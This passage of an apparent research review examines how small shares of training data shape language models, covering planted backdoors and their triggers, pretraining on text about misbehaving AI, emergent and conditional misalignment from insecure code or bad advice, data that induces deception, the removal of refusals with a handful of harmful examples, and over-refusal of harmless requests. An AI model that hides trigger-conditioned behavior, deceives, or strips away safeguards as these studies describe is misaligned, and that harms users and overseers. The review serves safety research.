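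The team also tested smaller shares with the weaker trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model. The finished agent showed the behavior on 0.8% of prompts at a share of 0.01% and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smaller share gave the higher rate, so the difference is probably noise. At 0.1%, three runs averaged 10.5%, but one reached 20.0%. The lower-share runs show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but not how its strength depends on the share.

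### Why the two trends differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, so they could calculate how much it had retained. Hu and colleagues could not make this comparison because the pretrained models could not yet act as agents. Their larger models may have kept more of the backdoor or learned it better in the first place.

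The measure that Hu and colleagues used, at least one success in 32 attempts, also makes a weak backdoor look strong. If every prompt and attempt had the same chance p,

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^32

then a rate of 92.7% would require a p of only about 8%, and a rate of 13.1% would require about 0.4%. The backdoor still grows stronger with size, but even in the largest model it may appear in only a small fraction of single attempts.

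The two studies mostly cover different model sizes. In HalfLife, persistence declines most clearly between 65 million and 709 million parameters, while the smallest agent in the other study had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion, persistence in HalfLife rises slightly in the table but falls slightly for two other versions of the planted text. The studies therefore don't clearly contradict each other at the sizes they share. Persistence could fall and then rise as models grow, but it would be odd for the turning point to be exactly where one study ends and the other begins.

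Training length may explain some of the rise. Every agent model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. If a smaller model forgets in proportionally fewer tokens, as the OLMo models did, the smallest agent model had nearly seven times as much opportunity to forget during pretraining as the largest. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by using about 40 tokens per parameter at every size. Their largest model therefore trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest, but it still retained less after fine-tuning.

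The kind of behavior probably matters more. A preference between companies affects how a model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on chat data changes those answers even if the data never mentions the companies. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean examples don't contain, so training on them affects the backdoor less. The agents' post-training included general instructions, safety examples and practice with commands, but nothing that taught the model to ignore the trigger.

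This difference could produce both trends if larger models learn more from each example. They would then learn a rare trigger better in pretraining, and fine-tuning would remove more of any preference it affects. The results for the gibberish and harmful-request backdoors fit this explanation, as does a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. But no experiment here tested a preference and a backdoor in the same models with the same post-training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

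The models in the agent study also went straight from pretraining to post-training, without the midtraining phase that many developers now use. Hu and colleagues say that midtraining's effect on planted text is unknown. Midtraining on clean data would give the model more time to forget the planted text, but any planted page selected for midtraining would make up a larger share of the data and appear later than it did in pretraining.

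## How small a share of the data can change a model's general behavior?

The planted preference between two companies, which mostly disappeared in post-training, is one example of a general behavior. Researchers have also tried to change broader conduct, such as how a model handles harmful requests. In one pretraining experiment, a 1% share of text on the right subject greatly changed a model's choices. In fine-tuning, the reported share of bad examples that spoils general conduct ranges from 1% to 75%, and most of these experiments can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of bad examples.

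### Why ordinary data opposes a general behavior

If a model simply matched its training data, then

rate of bad behavior in a context = bad examples in that context / all examples in that context

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples, and the assistant is rude in 100 of them. If the rude examples otherwise look like the rest, the model will be rude about 1% of the time. If all 100 contain an odd phrase that appears nowhere else, the model will be rude whenever the phrase appears and polite otherwise. Adding 90,000 polite examples without the phrase reduces the rudeness in the first case to 0.1%, but in the second case the model will still be rude whenever the phrase appears.

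By this reasoning, a general behavior should vary with the share of bad examples, while ordinary data should hardly affect a triggered one. But models generalize from one context to another, so the real effect of a small share can be much larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Some models also trained on synthetic articles, papers and stories about AI systems in high-stakes situations, where the AI either acted as its developers would want or did not. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI with a keyword filter, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data.

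Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
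|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | None | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Well-behaved AI, 1% throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI, 1% of midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, half of an extra final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misbehaving AI, 1% throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
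| Misbehaving AI, 1% of midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misbehaving AI, half of an extra final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, most of which lasted through post-training on about two million conversations and a round of preference training. The effect also carried over to 1,503 questions for which the team had written no synthetic documents. On those questions, making such text 1% of the data throughout training cut the rate from 39.6% to 5.9%.

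The evidence that training on text about misbehaving AI does harm is weaker. Choosing randomly between two actions gives 50%, so the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% may only mean the model had no firm preference. The rates of 67.2% and 73.5% are clearly above chance, but both come from synthetic text added late in training. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text.

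The two late placements use the same 0.5 billion tokens, but they make up 1% of the data being trained on at that point in one case and 50% in the other. The larger share had more effect before post-training, but that text also came later and had its own learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share. Either late placement is about 0.09% of the tokens in the whole run, yet it changed the model more before post-training than ten times as much text spread throughout the run. The size of the effect therefore can't be predicted from the total token count or the overall share.

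These results cover only two doses at each placement, none and one fixed amount, so they don't show how the effect varies with dose. The effect appears to saturate, because misalignment rates across checkpoints usually reached their final level early in midtraining. Tice and colleagues infer that much less text might have been enough.

The content mattered too. The team tried 881 million tokens of fiction with friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but it worked much less well than the 500 million tokens used in midtraining. The successful documents described situations like those in the test, and barely changed the models' scores on a separate test of broad personality traits. So 1% may be enough to change how a model acts in one kind of situation without changing its general character.

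### Rewriting harmful pages

In the AI experiment, removing text about the subject helped, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that removing harmful web pages in general had the opposite effect. They scored pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the data. They then gave each model safety training, fine-tuned it on harmless math problems, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Each row from the third onward adds to the one above it.

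| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus milder harmful pages, rewritten to explain the danger | 33.6% |
| Plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational text on why the requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Marking harmful passages with a special tag cut the rate further, to about 8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on the safest pages never learned to recognize harmful content and so couldn't respond to it properly. A filter that targets discussion of AI leaves most of that harmful content in place, which may be why the two results differ.

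Right after pretraining, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time with the standard model and 11% with the safety-pretrained one. Safety training brought both rates close to zero, and the difference reappeared only after the models were trained on the math problems. A test right after safety training would therefore have missed most of the effect of the pretraining data.

These shares are not small. The rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens. Each step also adds a different kind of text, so the falling rates don't show how the effect changes with the amount of any one kind, or how little of it would have worked.

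### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They scored the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

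Before any correction, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text, from 41.4 with none to 49.5 at 10%. After post-training, toxicity fell as the share increased over part of the range.

| Share of 4chan text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Both curves are U-shaped, though the one for supervised fine-tuning is nearly flat. The effect was larger with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text. Weak steering reduced toxicity to 36.3 in the model trained without 4chan data and to 16.3 in the model trained with 10% 4chan data.

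Li and colleagues explain this through the way models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than concepts, so some directions must overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1, and the product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

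√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

Three concepts in a plane can't all have an entanglement below 0.5. At an entanglement of 0.5, steering a model some distance along one concept's direction would also move it half that distance along another's.

In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features, rare features overlapped with other features more than common ones did, and adding data for the rare features reduced the overlap. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text can't suppress toxicity without disturbing something else. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 25% 4chan text, which supports this explanation.

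The team kept the amount of clean text constant, so adding toxic text raised the number of toxic tokens, their share and the length of training together. A share of 10% is also far from rare, and the best share could be different in a larger model. But Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might help explain why the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AI improved so much in post-training.

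### Broad misconduct from narrow examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The matching formula would predict no bad answers to such questions, because the training set contained none.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. To find the cause, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity into separate features. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model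 misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. The fine-tuning rewards bad advice, and strengthening a bad character makes that advice more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open-weight models to web text about villains and domination. On this account, a small fine-tuning set can have a broad effect because it strengthens a character the model has already learned.

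*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible.

### How many examples have to be bad?

To find how much bad data it takes to misalign a model, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, 75% insecure answers produced only mild misalignment. Both results look like threshold effects, with misalignment rates at or near zero below the threshold.

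The model's internal activity changed at a much smaller share of bad examples than its answers did. The feature for dubious characters became more active when just 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The threshold may therefore be partly a result of the test, which uses 44 prompts and counts only malicious or unethical answers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported effects at much smaller shares in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They added wrong medical answers to an ordinary instruction set and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Wrong answers equal to 1% of the ordinary data lowered the honesty score by a quarter for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models. They also reported deception rates on a second test, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer.

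| Bad examples relative to ordinary ones | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | Not listed | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | Not listed |
| 50% | 26.7% | Not listed |

Qwen's curve rises quickly and then levels off. Hu and colleagues describe a threshold of around 30% for Llama, but its rate falls again at 50%. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so Llama's rise from 25.7% to 30.6% is a difference of about nine answers and could be chance. The 2026 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the mixing test on four models and found more dishonesty and deception in all of them.

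### Separating count from share

In a set of 6,000 examples, raising the bad share from 25% to 75% increases the number of bad examples from 1,500 to 4,500 and cuts the number of good ones from 4,500 to 1,500. The threshold for health advice could therefore mean that the effect requires 1,500 bad examples, that it requires a quarter of the examples to be bad, or that 4,500 good examples are too few to prevent it. Hu and colleagues apparently kept the good data fixed, which would rule out the last explanation, but adding bad examples still raises their count and share together.

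A better design would start with a set of 6,000 examples, 1,500 of them bad, and compare two larger sets of 60,000, one with 1,500 bad examples and the other with 15,000. If the effect depends on the number of bad examples, both larger sets should misalign the model, but if it depends on their share, only the set with 15,000 should.

Some experiments come closer to testing the effect of share by keeping the bad examples and adding good ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to bad advice reduced misalignment only slightly, if at all, and the subject of the advice mattered far more. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added ordinary instructions that made up at most a third of the mixture. This lowered the share of bad examples only from 100% to 67%, which is too narrow a range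 to rule out an effect of share.

The choice of good examples can matter more than their number. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding selected safety examples worked well as a defense, even when they amounted to as little as 5% of the original data. Bad examples still made up about 95% of the mixture, so dilution can't explain the result.

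Even a dataset made up entirely of bad examples may not change a model's general behavior if training is short. During fine-tuning on such a dataset, the bad share stays at 100% while the number of exposures grows, so training length tests the effect of the number of exposures at a fixed share. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping early could avoid it.

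### Good examples can hide the problem

Adding good examples may make a general behavior appear only when something triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. They then asked the models the same open-ended questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples.

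| Test and share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, any mixture up to 90% | At most 0.4% | At most 2.1% |
| Coding format, 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding format, 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On plain questions, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed as the share of insecure code in the training examples rose to 90%. In the coding format, the rate rose steeply at first and, for GPT-4o, then nearly leveled off. Misalignment still appeared in that format when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, even when averaged over six training runs.

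The matching formula helps explain the gap. The model learns how to answer plain questions from the helpful chat, but none of that chat resembles the coding tasks, and every coding example is bad. The formula may also explain why the OpenAI team saw misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code. Their good examples were secure code, so the model learned nothing about ordinary chat from the mixture. This explanation is tentative because the two teams also used different code and graders.

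A similar split appeared when the good and bad examples had the same form. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a person bored on a fishing trip, but never to a person bored on a road trip.

Very few examples can change a model's general behavior if they share a distinctive feature. One dataset combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 (2.9% of the set) whose questions all asked for the same unusual format and whose answers matched details of Hitler's biography. After seven epochs of training, or 630 exposures to those 90 examples, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for the unusual format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of open-ended questions.

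Good examples seem to work better when they come after the bad ones. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, the researchers trained it on 10,000 helpful chats. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on plain questions and to 0.41% in the coding format. This test kept the number of bad examples the same but changed both their overall share and the order of training.

### How few examples restore refusals?

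Realigning a model can take much less data than misaligning it. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

Refusals of harmful requests are also easy to remove and restore. Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful examples, repeated for five epochs, could undo the safety training of an OpenAI model. Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding safety examples to fine-tuning data makes models safer. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) weakened the refusals of several models with 100 harmful examples, then trained each model on a single refusal for ten epochs. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

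| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models kept their skills on the ordinary tasks the team tested. The refusal even worked against a backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests after a trigger, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 92.7% to 0.0%. This fits the earlier finding that directly opposing examples remove a backdoor more easily than unrelated examples do.

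Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients. The parameter changes that restore refusals lie along a few directions, almost opposite to the changes that harmful training produces, so a training step on one refusal reverses much of the damage. But the team used an optimization method to choose that refusal from 256 candidates, and all the models had already learned to refuse during their original training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one example could teach refusal from scratch.

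Small safety sets can also make a model refuse too much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different numbers of safety examples, then tested it on harmful requests and on harmless ones that only sound dangerous. These are the results when every safety example was a plain refusal.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 46% |
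| 512 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 25% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 18% |

The drop in harmful answers had almost levelled off at 256 examples, while refusals of harmless requests kept increasing with each doubling. If the other training data stayed the same, the share of safety examples rose along with their number, so this design can't separate the effects of share and number either. The content of the examples again made a large difference. When the examples explained the danger without stating a refusal, the model answered between 65% and 71% of the harmless requests with 256 to 1,024 examples, and still answered few of the harmful ones.

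Another remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *STAR-1* (2025) used 1,000 safety examples to train models that reason before answering. With up to 915 harmless look-alikes added, two of these models answered 78.1% of harmless requests, up from 68.9%, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.
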